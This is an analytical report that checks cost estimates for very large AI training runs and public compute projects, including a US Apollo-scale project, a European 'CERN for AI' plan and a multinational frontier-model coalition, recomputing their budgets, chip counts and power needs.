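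The $1 billion forecast is almost due, and public evidence does not show whether it is correct. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had said that developers would spend close to $1 billion on a single training run as early as 2024. In September 2025, Epoch AI still estimated the amortized compute cost of frontier models in the hundreds of millions of dollars. The largest run with a public estimate is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At 40 percent of peak 16-bit speed, that would take about 350 million H100-hours, which would cost $700 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Cottier and colleagues found that estimates based on rental prices were about twice as high as those based on owned hardware, so the true cost could be nearer $350 million.

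### Whether the trend has held

Grok 4 was on trend. It came out in July 2025, 28 months after GPT-4, and took 25 times as much compute to train, which works out to fourfold growth a year.

OpenAI's own models departed from the trend. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* estimates that an on-trend GPT-5 would have used 10²⁷ FLOP in pretraining, the first and traditionally largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. GPT-5 probably used less training compute than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to OpenAI's decision to focus on post-training, the later stage that improves reasoning and other skills, and to apply it to a smaller model. Epoch expected growth to resume with the next generation. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but there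 appears to be no public compute estimate for it or for any other frontier model of 2026.

Epoch's target of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2030 does not depend on unbroken growth. Grok 4 used so much training compute that growth of only threefold a year from July 2025 would reach the target. If Grok 4 still holds the record at the end of 2026, the required rate rises to 4.5-fold a year.

Future growth may also cost more than past growth because less of it can come from longer training runs and busier chips. IFP notes that GPT-4 took about 70 times as much compute as GPT-3 on a cluster only six times as fast, because OpenAI ran it for 95 days instead of 15 and kept the chips busier. IFP calculated that these two methods could increase compute by at most another factor of 11, equivalent to about 18 months of growth. Developers have reason to stop well before that, since a very long run would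 finish with outdated chips and methods. Epoch AI found that longer runs had contributed about a third of all growth since 2018 and warned that compute could grow more slowly after 2027 if runs stop getting longer.

Developers could make up the difference by buying more chips. If compute is to grow 4.5-fold a year and compute per dollar improves by 50 percent a year, spending on the cluster has to triple each year when run length is fixed. It has to grow only 2.5-fold when runs get 20 percent longer each year, as they have since 2010. After four years, the cluster would cost about twice as much with fixed run length as with lengthening runs.

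Companies' spending commitments provide another check. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) judges continued growth in compute to be technically feasible until about 2030 and cites OpenAI's announced plan to spend $500 billion on infrastructure. Epoch's $200 billion cluster would take 40 percent of that sum, and the forum commenter's would take over 70 percent. But the $500 billion has to cover much more than one training run. Epoch AI found that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, and the company also has to serve its customers. It could use the same machines for those purposes before and after a big run, but the three-month version of Epoch's run would draw more power than the 10 gigawatts OpenAI is aiming for across all its Stargate sites.

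## A US project funded at Apollo's share of GDP

Epoch AI's projections to 2030 estimate the price of a given training run. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025), also from Epoch AI, starts with a budget instead and calculates the largest training run it could pay for. It assumes that a US project receives the share of GDP that NASA received at the height of the Apollo programme, about $244 billion a year, and estimates that this could pay for a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* had judged a run of that size likely to be possible by 2030.

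In their scenario, the US government starts the project, brings private companies' AI computing under one organisation and spends a share of GDP similar to that of the Manhattan or Apollo programme at its peak. They assume plentiful money and political support because they wanted to find the physical limits. They neither predict nor recommend such a project.

### From a budget to a training run

The Manhattan Project cost about 0.4 percent of GDP at its peak, a share equal to $122 billion today. NASA's whole budget peaked at about 0.8 percent, or $244 billion. Berg and Ho assume an AGI project would receive that larger amount each year for three years, for a total of $732 billion. Chessen and Martell used 0.4 percent for both the Manhattan Project and Apollo, which would give an AGI project about half as much.

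A footnote in the post multiplies the budget by six terms. The table shows the result after each step.

| Step | Multiply by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget | – | $244 billion |
| Three years, with each dollar buying 30% more compute every year | 1 + 1.3 + 1.3² = 3.99 | $974 billion at first-year prices |
| Share spent on hardware | 0.8 | $779 billion |
| FLOP per second per dollar (H100, 16-bit) | 2.2 × 10¹⁰ | 1.7 × 10²² FLOP per second |
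| Length of the run, 100 days | 8.64 million seconds | 1.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| Utilization | 0.4 | 5.9 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| Switch from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic | 2 | 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP |

The multiplication is correct, but Berg and Ho then describe 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP as about 10,000 times GPT-4's training compute, when it is about 5,700 times. The 10,000 multiple fits their headline figure of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, which lies between this result and one from a second method.

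The price assumption looks cautious. An H100 performs just under 10¹⁵ FLOPs per second in 16-bit arithmetic, so at 2.2 × 10¹⁰ FLOPs per second per dollar, each chip costs about $45,000. Including the fifth of the budget spent on other things, the cost per H100-equivalent is $56,000 in the first year and $33,000 in the third. OpenAI's Abilene site cost about $31,000 per H100-equivalent in 2026, though that figure excludes some running costs. At Berg and Ho's prices, the project would own 17 million H100-equivalents.

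The schedule is less conservative, because a 100-day run ending in December 2027 has to begin in September, while three years of spending from July 2025 would last until mid-2028. If the third year's chips arrived too late for the run, it would reach only 6.8 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

Utilization of 40 percent is also hard to achieve on new hardware. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that steady pretraining on Nvidia's B300 chips reached 21 percent of their peak 16-bit speed, or 18 percent including the slow warm-up after each restart. This is one developer's result, and a national project could hire better engineers. But at 18 percent, Berg and Ho's budget would buy 5.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, less than half what they calculated.

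The formula also assumes that the project uses all its chips for a single 100-day training run. That is possible, but the project would have to do all the experiments needed to design the run beforehand, when it had fewer chips.

### The route through Nvidia's revenue

In their second method, Berg and Ho estimated how much computing power the country would have anyway. They took Nvidia's data-centre revenue for 2023 and 2024, multiplied it by the US share of the world's AI compute and subtracted depreciation over four years. This gave $99 billion of training hardware in the United States in mid-2025. Extending the revenue trend gave further spending of about $230 billion a year, close to the Apollo budget. Together, the old and new hardware would amount to 27 million H100-equivalents, which they said could do about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days.

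That last step does not match their formula. At an H100's 8-bit speed, 27 million chips running for 100 days at 40 percent utilization produce 1.8 × 10²⁹ FLOP. To reach 3 × 10²⁹, the chips would have to run at 65 percent utilization, or for about 160 days.

The second method also yields over 50 percent more chips for roughly the same yearly spending. The $99 billion of existing hardware explains only a small part of the gap, and the rest comes from assuming that a dollar buys more compute. Berg and Ho left out Google's TPUs, which they estimate made up about a quarter of AI computing capacity in mid-2024. Including them would raise the total.

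The two methods also differ in who pays, which matters more for a cost estimate. In the first, the government spends $244 billion a year, while in the second, private companies spend nearly all of the money and the government takes control of what they have bought. The owners would presumably want compensation, but the post includes no figure for it. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so the government would negotiate mostly with those five companies.

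The revenue trend has proved too low. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025 and projects that the stock will grow two- to threefold in 2026. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that about 75 percent of the computing power in its dataset was in the United States. If the same share holds for all AI chips, the country would have 30 to 45 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026, more than Berg and Ho expected for the end of 2027.

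### How much power the chips need

Berg and Ho calculated that 27 million H100-equivalents would need 7.4 gigawatts. They started from Nvidia's rating of 10,200 watts for a server with eight H100s, added 10 percent for cooling and other overheads, and assumed that new chips become 40 percent more energy-efficient each year. They then multiplied by 0.4 for utilization, which lowered the estimate from 18.5 gigawatts to 7.4.

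The utilization factor does not belong in the power calculation. Utilization of 40 percent means that a chip performs 40 percent of the arithmetic it could do in theory. The rest of the time, the chip is often moving data or waiting for other chips, and it still draws power.

*Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* (Latif, Newkirk and colleagues, 2024) reports that an eight-H100 server with the same 10,200-watt rating peaked at about 8,400 watts while training models at Brookhaven National Laboratory. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty in AI Training* (Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) combines those data with results from a cluster of up to 64 servers. Training a model the size of GPT-3 drew an average of 7,670 watts per server, or 75 percent of the rating, and the highest peak was 8,760 watts. An idle server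 drew 1,800 watts. Berg and Ho's factor would mean an average of only 4,080 watts during training.

In *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation*, Enskat and Wiesner (2026) measured utilization and power together on single chips. An A100 drew 189 watts at 0.4 percent utilization and 307 watts at 28 percent, so power rose 62 percent while utilization rose about 70-fold. Power rose steadily with utilization when arithmetic was the bottleneck, but from a high base.

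Scaling the 18.5 gigawatts by the measured H100 figures gives an average draw of about 14 gigawatts and peaks of 15 to 16, which a grid connection has to cover. Cooling could raise these figures. Berg and Ho assume an overhead of 10 percent, while Epoch AI assumes a peak overhead of 20 percent for companies such as Google and Amazon and 40 percent for most others.

As a separate check, the table uses Epoch AI's estimates for the five largest data centres in late 2026 to show how much power, excluding cooling, 27 million H100-equivalents would need at each site's efficiency.

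| Site | IT power | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per gigawatt | IT power for 27 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 | 1.18 million | 23 GW |
| New Carlisle | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 0.79 million | 34 GW |
| Stargate Abilene | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 1.24 million | 22 GW |
| Meta Prometheus | 676 MW | 770,000 | 1.14 million | 24 GW |
| Fairwater Atlanta | 636 MW | 769,000 | 1.21 million | 22 GW |

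New Carlisle needs the most power per H100-equivalent because it uses Amazon's own Trainium2 chips. OpenAI's whole fleet needs a similar amount of power per H100-equivalent to these sites. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts the 1.9 gigawatts that OpenAI reported for the end of 2025 into 1.74 million H100-equivalents. At that rate, 27 million would need 29 gigawatts. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, the conversion relies on the power of the servers that hold each type of chip.

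Chips bought in 2027 should need less power for the same computing. At the efficiency Epoch projects for Meta's planned Hyperion site, it would take about 12 gigawatts of IT power. A project that bought its chips over three years would have a mix of older and newer ones, so 18.5 gigawatts is a reasonable planning figure and 7.4 is much too low.

### What the missing gigawatts would change

The correction affects the schedule far more than the budget. Berg and Ho estimate that 7.4 gigawatts of new power plants would cost about $8 billion. At the same rate, 18.5 gigawatts would cost $20 billion, which is under 3 percent of three years' spending.

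They argued that chips would run short before power did. Developers already planned to install 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity in 2027, enough for a 7.4-gigawatt cluster. They cited past examples of around 10 gigawatts within a very small region to show that this much generation can be built in one place, and Egypt's large gas-plant programme to show that construction can go much faster than usual. But 18.5 gigawatts is about twice both the planned gas capacity and the capacity in those small regions.

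Their other option was to enlarge a site already under way using the Defense Production Act, which lets the president give national needs priority in industrial orders. They assumed plans for 3.4 gigawatts at Abilene, Texas, and 4.5 at Homer City, Pennsylvania. Raising either site to 7.4 gigawatts would take about 2 to 3 percent of Texas's generating capacity or 6 percent of Pennsylvania's. Reaching 18.5 gigawatts would take about 10 percent of Texas's or 29 percent of Pennsylvania's, which would affect other electricity users in the state.

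Berg and Ho chose a single site because it is the hardest case for power. Splitting the run among many sites would ease the problem, but the total power needed would still be enormous. The 99 AI data centres that Epoch tracks, most of them in the United States, have a combined capacity of 20.4 gigawatts including cooling. The largest planned site, Microsoft's in Wisconsin, would have about 2.3 gigawatts before cooling.

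### What merging the laboratories would add

Berg and Ho also estimate that, even without an Apollo-sized budget, putting the country's AI computing under one organisation would give the largest project four to five times as much compute as before. Training compute grows by about that factor each year, so consolidation alone would bring progress forward by about a year.

Later data roughly support them. Epoch AI's median estimates for December 2025 give OpenAI 1.74 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's laboratory 1.00 million and SpaceXAI 0.62 million. Together they have 6.1 million, or 3.5 times OpenAI's share. At growth of four to five times a year, that increase equals nine to eleven months of growth. Taking over chips that cloud companies rent to other customers would add more.

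The gain comes only once, and the post does not estimate its cost. Epoch AI found that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between research and serving customers. A project that used every chip for 100 days would have to shut down the products that bring in most of the companies' AI revenue.

Berg and Ho say that consolidation and the Apollo budget together would put the largest training run about two years ahead of schedule. Grok 3, the largest model when they wrote, used an estimated 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in early 2025. If training compute grew fourfold each year, the largest runs would reach 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in early 2029 and 3 × 10²⁹ near the end of that year. A run of the smaller size at the end of 2027 would therefore be a little over one year ahead, and one of the larger size nearly two years ahead.

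### What the authors warned about

Berg and Ho acknowledged that they had ignored the effect of the project's extra demand on prices. Their formula assumes that price-performance improves by 30 percent each year, even as the government spends nearly $200 billion a year on hardware. If price-performance did not improve at all, the training run would shrink from 1.2 × 10²⁹ to 8.9 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Demand has already raised prices without a national project, according to Epoch AI, which reported in May 2026 that the hourly price of renting a GPU had risen by about 30 percent during the year and attributed the rise to demand from OpenAI and Anthropic.

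They also worried about war. A conflict over Taiwan might persuade Washington to start such a project, but it could also cut off the supply of Nvidia's chips, which come mainly from Taiwanese factories. The project would then be unable to buy the hardware it needed, even with enough money. They thought a war might also make the government try harder.

Time could also be short. A developer normally works up to a large run through smaller experiments and trial runs, and each has to finish before the next can use its results. Extra chips do little to speed this up. Berg and Ho suggested that this process might partly explain why GPT-4.5 took longer to train than expected. The project they describe would attempt a jump in scale of almost three orders of magnitude in two and a half years.

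### After the spending of 2026

In July 2025, an Apollo-sized budget roughly matched what Berg and Ho expected US buyers to spend on AI hardware each year. AI spending is now far higher than that budget. Epoch AI expected worldwide AI capital spending to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, equal to about 3 percent of US GDP. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend about as much on capital projects this year as the project's three-year budget, although not all of their spending is for AI.

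The budget is still large compared with any single laboratory's. OpenAI expected to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, a fifth of the Apollo sum. But it forecast internally that it would have "low double-digit" gigawatts of data-centre capacity in 2027. The 17 million H100-equivalents in Berg and Ho's first calculation would need about 12 gigawatts if the utilization factor is left out. If OpenAI meets its forecast, one company might have about as much computing power as Berg and Ho calculated for the entire national project, on the same date.

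A project that started now would also finish later. At Abilene's price of $31,000 per H100-equivalent, with the same budget and the same 30 percent yearly improvement, the formula gives about 31 million H100-equivalents after three years and a run of 2.1 × 10²⁹ FLOP in late 2029 or early 2030. Epoch AI expected a run of this size to be possible at roughly that time without a national project. The money alone would therefore give the project little or no lead over the private trend, and most of the acceleration would have to come from combining the companies' machines with the government's.

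If three-quarters of the $1 trillion is spent in the United States, matching the industry again would take about $750 billion a year, up from Berg and Ho's $244 billion. The new figure is 2.5 percent of GDP, three times NASA's share at the peak of Apollo.

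## The €31.5 billion plan for a European "CERN for AI"

*CERN for AI* (Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, 2024) proposes a public AI laboratory modelled on CERN, the particle physics centre near Geneva that European governments fund jointly. It was published by the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank then called the International Center for Future Generations, and estimates that the laboratory's first three years would cost €31.5 billion. The paper lists the equipment and staff the laboratory would need and adds up their costs, whereas Berg and Ho started from a budget and calculated what it could buy. The estimate is easy to check because a single footnote contains nearly all the inputs.

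### The parts list

The biggest expense is 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 superchips. Each combines an ordinary processor with two B200 accelerators, the generation after the H100. Connections within each rack add 28 percent to the price of the chips, and connections between racks add another 15 percent. The laboratory would employ 3,000 people at an average of €500,000 a year.

| Item | Stated inputs | Published (€ billion) | Recomputed (€ billion) |
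|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 200,000 × €65,000 | 13.0 | 13.00 |
| Interconnect | 28% + 15% of the chip price | 5.0 | 5.59 |
| Buildings, cooling and power equipment | 470 MW × €14 million | 6.5 | 6.58 |
| Energy | 470 MW for three years at €0.07 per kWh | 1.5 | 0.86 |
| Staff | 3,000 × €500,000 × 3 years | 4.5 | 4.50 |
| Other operations | Lump sum | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Total | | 31.5 | 31.53 |

The figures for chips and staff are correct, but the one for energy is not. Juijn and colleagues assume that the equipment runs at 80 percent of capacity and that cooling and other overheads add 25 percent. These two factors cancel out, so the laboratory draws 470 megawatts on average, or about 12.4 billion kilowatt-hours over three years. At €0.07 per kilowatt-hour, that costs about €0.9 billion. The published €1.5 billion would require a price of about €0.12 per kilowatt-hour.

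Correcting only the energy figure would lower the total to €30.9 billion. But the published interconnect figure is too low by almost the same amount, so the stated inputs still add up to €31.5 billion. If the 15 percent applies to a price that already includes the 28 percent, interconnect costs €6.1 billion and the total is €32.1 billion. All of these totals are within the plan's recommended budget of €30–35 billion.

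The list has no separate item for security, although the plan calls for protecting the most sensitive work against most standard operations by leading state hackers. On the other hand, the list includes three full years of electricity and salaries, which assumes that the machines and all 3,000 staff are in place from the first day.

### How the hardware compares with the clusters of 2026

A B200 in one of these superchips performs about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs per second in 16-bit arithmetic, roughly two and a half times as many as an H100. The plan's 400,000 B200s therefore have about as much computing power as 1 million H100s.

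That is almost exactly the size of OpenAI's Abilene site in late 2026, and about two-thirds the size of Colossus 2. But Juijn and colleagues would allow the chips to be spread across up to five campuses. With five, each would have about 200,000 H100-equivalents, twice as many as the largest cluster had in September 2024 but about a seventh as many as Colossus 2.

Abilene, which uses chips of the same generation, also provides a check on the 470-megawatt figure. At Abilene's power per H100-equivalent, the European laboratory would need about 810 megawatts, which would raise the cost of buildings and power equipment from €6.6 billion to €11.3 billion. Energy would cost €1.5 billion, which matches the published figure. That may be a coincidence, or the authors may have calculated the energy cost from a higher power estimate than the one in their footnote.

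With 810 megawatts, the whole plan would cost about €37 billion. Its capital cost would be close to €30 billion, or $32 billion at the typical 2024 exchange rate of about $1.08 per euro. That is close to Epoch AI's estimate for Abilene, so the plan's prices look reasonable and its power requirement is the input that most needs correcting.

### What the laboratory would do

The plan called for 200,000 superchips so that the laboratory would be competitive with leading private companies in 2026. At the time of writing, OpenAI and xAI were expected to have campuses with 100,000 GB200s each by 2025. Google had already ordered at least 400,000 of the superchips, on top of millions of its own TPUs. The plan aimed to match a leading cluster, which is a lower target than matching all of a leading company's chips.

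The difference has since grown. If OpenAI's computing power grows in 2026 at the rate Epoch AI expects for the world total, the company will have 3.5 to 5.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of the year.

Juijn and colleagues write about "advanced AI", which covers general-purpose models such as GPT-4 and the systems built on them, and do not promise AGI. They advise the EU against competing with American companies at the current way of developing AI, where those companies have secret methods, more experience and better infrastructure. The laboratory would instead run three to ten research programmes on neglected ways of making AI trustworthy, in the hope that at least one succeeds.

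They suggest several candidates. Neurosymbolic systems combine neural networks with explicit logical rules, which might make their reasoning more reliable. Another programme could try to build AI with a mathematical proof that it stays within set limits, and a third could design systems that imitate human reasoning closely enough to be predictable. They also suggest mechanistic interpretability, which studies the patterns inside a trained model, partly because further progress seems to need a lot of compute.

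If the laboratory used every chip for 100 days at 40 percent of top speed, it could complete a training run of about 3.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, seven times the estimate for Grok 4. If five programmes shared the chips equally, each could complete a run of about 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Both figures are far below the 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP that Epoch AI projected for the largest run of 2030. Juijn and colleagues expected OpenAI and Microsoft to build a cluster between 2028 and 2030 that could train models with 10,000 to 100,000 times GPT-4's compute, compared with about 175 times for their own laboratory.

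### From €31.5 billion to €35 billion

The plan rounds its total to a budget of €30–35 billion, and the Centre for Future Generations' *CERN for AI* web page gives only the top of that range, €35 billion. *Building CERN for AI*, the Centre's follow-up from January 2025, repeats the €30–35 billion range, with about €25 billion of it for data centres, and later refers to "the initial €35 billion". The increase from €31.5 billion to €35 billion comes from rounding, since the follow-up has no new parts list or prices.

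Most of what it adds on funding is about who would pay. The EU, member governments and private partners such as data-centre operators would provide the core funding up front. The 2024 report had already called it unrealistic to take this much from the existing EU budget and suggested joint borrowing, which EU governments had used to raise more than €700 billion during the pandemic. A laboratory financed this way would need a plan to repay the debt.

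The follow-up adds three less predictable sources of income: companies paying for particular research programmes, licence fees for the laboratory's models, and rent from spare computing capacity. The Centre does not estimate any of them and recommends budgeting conservatively.

If the laboratory rented out a tenth of its hardware all year at $2 an hour per H100-equivalent, it would earn about $1.75 billion, slightly more than its annual payroll. But this assumes customers take every hour, and rental prices tend to fall as chips age. The laboratory would also have less computing power for its own research, which is the reason for buying so much hardware.

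The Centre estimates that AI chips last four years on average, so the project's chips would need replacing about a year after the three-year budget ran out. Based on the published figures, salaries, energy and operations would continue to cost about €2.3 billion a year.

Later in 2025, the Centre for Future Generations' *Response to the call for evidence on a European strategy for AI* argued that RAISE, a research body planned by the European Commission, could become the research hub of a CERN for AI. It would use the public share of the computing power in Europe's planned "gigafactories", large AI data centres with public and private owners. Science|Business reported that a €20 billion EU fund would support four gigafactories with around 100,000 advanced chips each. That is about as many chips in total as in the 2024 plan. Moving computing, the largest cost, out of the hub's budget would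 make the hub much cheaper, but taxpayers would still pay for the public share of the hardware.

### Why other European proposals cost more

Juijn and colleagues write that European proposals of this kind cost between €25 billion and €110 billion, but they do not say which proposals these two figures come from. The upper figure may be the midpoint of the €100–120 billion that Renda (2024) suggests in *Towards a European large-scale initiative on Artificial Intelligence*. His paper also lists two €10 billion proposals, one by Robert Praas for a European language model and one by Francesca Bria for public digital infrastructure.

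The best-known request comes from *Moonshot in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), published by CLAIRE, a confederation of European AI laboratories, and the robotics association euRobotics. It asks for roughly €100 billion of public money between 2024 and 2029. It compares the annual sum with the budgets of CERN (about 12 times as much) and NASA (73 percent), which helps readers judge whether Europe could afford it. However, it does not break the total down into chips, buildings or staff, so readers cannot judge whether the amount is right.

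| Proposal | Total | Period | Average per year | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praas | €10 billion | Not stated | – | Open language models in three sizes |
| Bria | €10 billion | 6–24 months | – | Open AI tools, data spaces, digital IDs and payments |
| Juijn and colleagues | €31.5 billion | 3 years | €10.5 billion | One laboratory with up to five computing campuses |
| CLAIRE and euRobotics | About €100 billion | 6 years | €16.7 billion | A central facility and a network of centres, including robotics |
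| Renda | €100–120 billion | 7 years | €14–17 billion | Research and use of AI in science, industry and public services |

Much of the difference between the estimates comes from the length of the programmes. CLAIRE and euRobotics ask for more than three times as much as Juijn and colleagues in total, but only 1.6 times as much per year. Running Juijn and colleagues' smaller laboratory for six years and replacing its chips and interconnect once at the original prices would cost about €57 billion.

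A wider scope could account for the rest. CLAIRE and euRobotics want generative AI that can work safely in the physical world, which requires test facilities and curated data as well as computing. Renda's programme combines several earlier proposals and would range from basic research to deploying AI in hospitals and government offices. Neither proposal gives enough detail to show how much these additions would cost.

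In 2024 the Commission's scientific advisers proposed a narrower plan, also described as a "CERN for AI", for an institute to help scientists use AI. They did not estimate its cost, and their chair, Nicole Grobert, told Science|Business that this was for the Commission to decide.

### Is it too big, or too small?

Juijn and colleagues expect readers to object to putting so much money into one centralised project. They argue that a large investment is less risky than a small one, because a small laboratory would probably produce inferior models that few people would use. They illustrate this with a curve on which small budgets lose money and large ones make it, but the numbers are invented. They add that a failed laboratory could recover most of its infrastructure investment by renting out the machines. That is plausible in the first year or two, but much less so after three years if the chips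 last only four.

The opposite worry is that American companies will outspend Europe. A week after OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, with a first investment of $100 billion, the Centre published its follow-up, which argued that Stargate had not yet secured its funding and that the Chinese company DeepSeek had succeeded with relatively few resources. Both arguments now look weaker. OpenAI's Abilene site alone now has about as much computing power as the whole European plan would provide, and the Centre later wrote that DeepSeek had needed infrastructure investments comparable to those of Western laboratories.

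Other critics doubt that Europe needs a new institution of this size. *‘Cern for AI’ seen as a positive step* (Hogan, 2025) collected reactions to the gigafactories, and several also apply to the Centre's plan. Kimmo Koski, who heads Finland's national computing centre, wanted the EU to make better use of EuroHPC, its existing supercomputing partnership. Juijn and colleagues had counted only about 32,000 AI chips in EuroHPC's eight supercomputers, mostly from older generations. They also argued that spreading chips across every member country would slow large training runs too much, because the chips must constantly exchange data.

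Elliot Jones of the Ada Lovelace Institute thought a CERN for AI should help people benefit from AI responsibly instead of racing to train ever-bigger models. The Centre's plan partly addresses this objection by putting trustworthiness first, but it still assumes any successful approach will need a great deal of compute.

Matteo Cinelli, a computer scientist in Rome, feared slow and bureaucratic institutions. The Centre proposes a Joint Undertaking, an EU legal form that allows private partners and competitive salaries. EuroHPC, an existing Joint Undertaking, began work ten months after the Commission proposed it. But it has struggled to recruit, and had only 36 staff when EU auditors reviewed its 2023 accounts, compared with the 3,000 the new laboratory would need.

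Reddel and Pataki warn in *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* that catching up will cost more the longer the EU waits. The same 200,000 superchips should get cheaper over time, but matching the leaders costs more each year. At Abilene's price, and with a 30 percent improvement in compute per dollar, a site as large as Epoch AI projects Meta's Hyperion to be in January 2028 would cost almost $90 billion, more than three times the capital cost of the 2024 plan.

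## Multinational projects and how to divide the bill

The Centre for Future Generations estimated the cost of a European laboratory that would avoid competing directly with American companies. A larger group of governments could instead try to match those companies. Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, estimates that building a frontier model, one as good as the best in the world, would cost such a group roughly $500 billion over four years.

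Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, wrote the essay in June 2026, just after the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the order, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). Leicht argues that US allies need their own frontier model at almost any price if US policy stays this volatile and the best AI determines who has economic and military power. He is not sure that either condition holds, and he predicts that "none of this will happen".

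### What the $500 billion would buy

| Item | Leicht's inputs | Cost ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | About 3 million Blackwell-class chips, 5–6 gigawatts | 275–300 |
| Political support | Subsidies and payments to people and industries affected | 80 |
| Staff | About 3,150 people, plus compensation for shares they give up | 65 |
| Existing AI companies | Roughly half the sector in the member countries | 25 |
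| Temporary computing | Rented chips and government supercomputers | 25 |
| Grid and power plants | Some generating capacity of its own | 10 |
| Electricity | Lump sum | 3 |
| Foreign AI agents | First 18 months | 3 |
| Total | | 486–511 |

The price of the hardware looks reasonable. Blackwell is the Nvidia generation that includes the B200, so 3 million chips equal about 7.5 million H100-equivalents. That works out to $37,000 to $40,000 per H100-equivalent, compared with about $31,000 at OpenAI's Abilene site. Leicht expects the project to pay more because it would have little experience of building data centres and would be buying in a crowded market. His power figure is slightly low. At Abilene's efficiency, the chips would draw about 6 gigawatts before cooling and 7 gigawatts with it.

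He underestimates the cost of electricity and overestimates senior researchers' pay, though both errors are small relative to his total. At $60 per megawatt-hour, 5.5 gigawatts costs $2.9 billion a year, so his $3 billion pays for about one year at full load. If the data centres opened at a steady pace over four years, the bill would be nearly $6 billion. His staff budget includes $10 billion for 150 senior researchers earning $5–8 million a year, but four years of that pay comes to $3–5 billion.

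The $80 billion for political support has no counterpart in the other estimates. It would hold down energy bills, subsidise industrial electricity, pay regions that host data centres and compensate people the project harms. Leicht says this is in effect "a package of bribes", though he thinks governments might want to spend some of the money anyway. Without the $80 billion, the project would cost about $420 billion.

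He does not estimate two other costs. He expects Washington to put pressure on the members through trade and security, which could be expensive for them. He also expects governments to keep subsidising the laboratory while it looks for customers.

The project would also depend on Nvidia for its chips, so the US could stop it with export controls. Leicht proposes that members threaten to withhold things American chipmakers need, such as lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML. Replying to Leicht in *The Future's Not Set*, guywj suggests that allies first use this leverage to demand access to American models, which would presumably cost much less than building their own.

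### Would it reach the frontier?

Leicht sized the hardware to match what one major American laboratory had already scheduled. OpenAI forecast that it would have about twice that in 2027, "low double-digit" gigawatts. He argues that the project needs less than OpenAI because it would have few customers at first. That fits Epoch AI's estimate that serving customers took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025.

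Timing is a bigger problem. Leicht's build takes four years, so the project would reach OpenAI's 2027 research capacity only around 2030. If it then used all 7.5 million H100-equivalents for 100 days, with 8-bit arithmetic and 40 percent utilization, it could complete a training run of about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, a quarter of the largest run Epoch AI projected for 2030. Leicht hopes for a frontier model about two years after launch, when many of the chips would not yet be in place.

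He also expects the price to rise by about $100 billion for every six months of delay, so a project starting in mid-2027 would cost around $700 billion. If the whole increase came from hardware, hardware spending would grow by about 70 percent in the first year. Between 2019 and 2025, the hardware cost of the leading AI supercomputers grew faster, by about 90 percent a year. As with the European plan, waiting raises the price only for a project that has to keep up with the leaders.

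### Could the coalition afford it?

Leicht considers the EU, Canada and Australia the most likely members. He would also invite Britain, Japan and South Korea but doubts they would reliably join, because they depend on the US for security and might get a better deal from it on their own.

The smaller group has a combined GDP of roughly $24 trillion, so $125 billion a year would be about 0.5 percent of it. Adding Britain, Japan and South Korea lowers this to under 0.4 percent, close to the share of US GDP spent on the Manhattan Project at its peak. If members paid in proportion to GDP, the EU's total contribution would fall the most, from about $415 billion in the smaller group to $295 billion in the larger one.

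Leicht told the non-profit 80,000 Hours that the larger group could afford $500 billion, but that probably no treasury would be happy to pay its share. The project has no clear business case, and both voters and the US government could turn against it.

The EU would have particular trouble raising the money. Brookings points out that every member state must agree to changes to the EU's long-term budget and sources of revenue, and that the EU starts repaying its pandemic borrowing in 2028. Opponents would probably also challenge new joint borrowing in court.

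### Cheaper plans with different aims

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) is much more optimistic about the cost. Its 29 authors, who include the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, propose a partnership of countries other than the US and China. They think these countries could probably produce frontier models for the next few years by pooling the computing they have, plan to build or could soon build. Keeping up after that would probably take significantly more investment. Public AI (2025) had already proposed a similar "Airbus for AI" with public and private backing.

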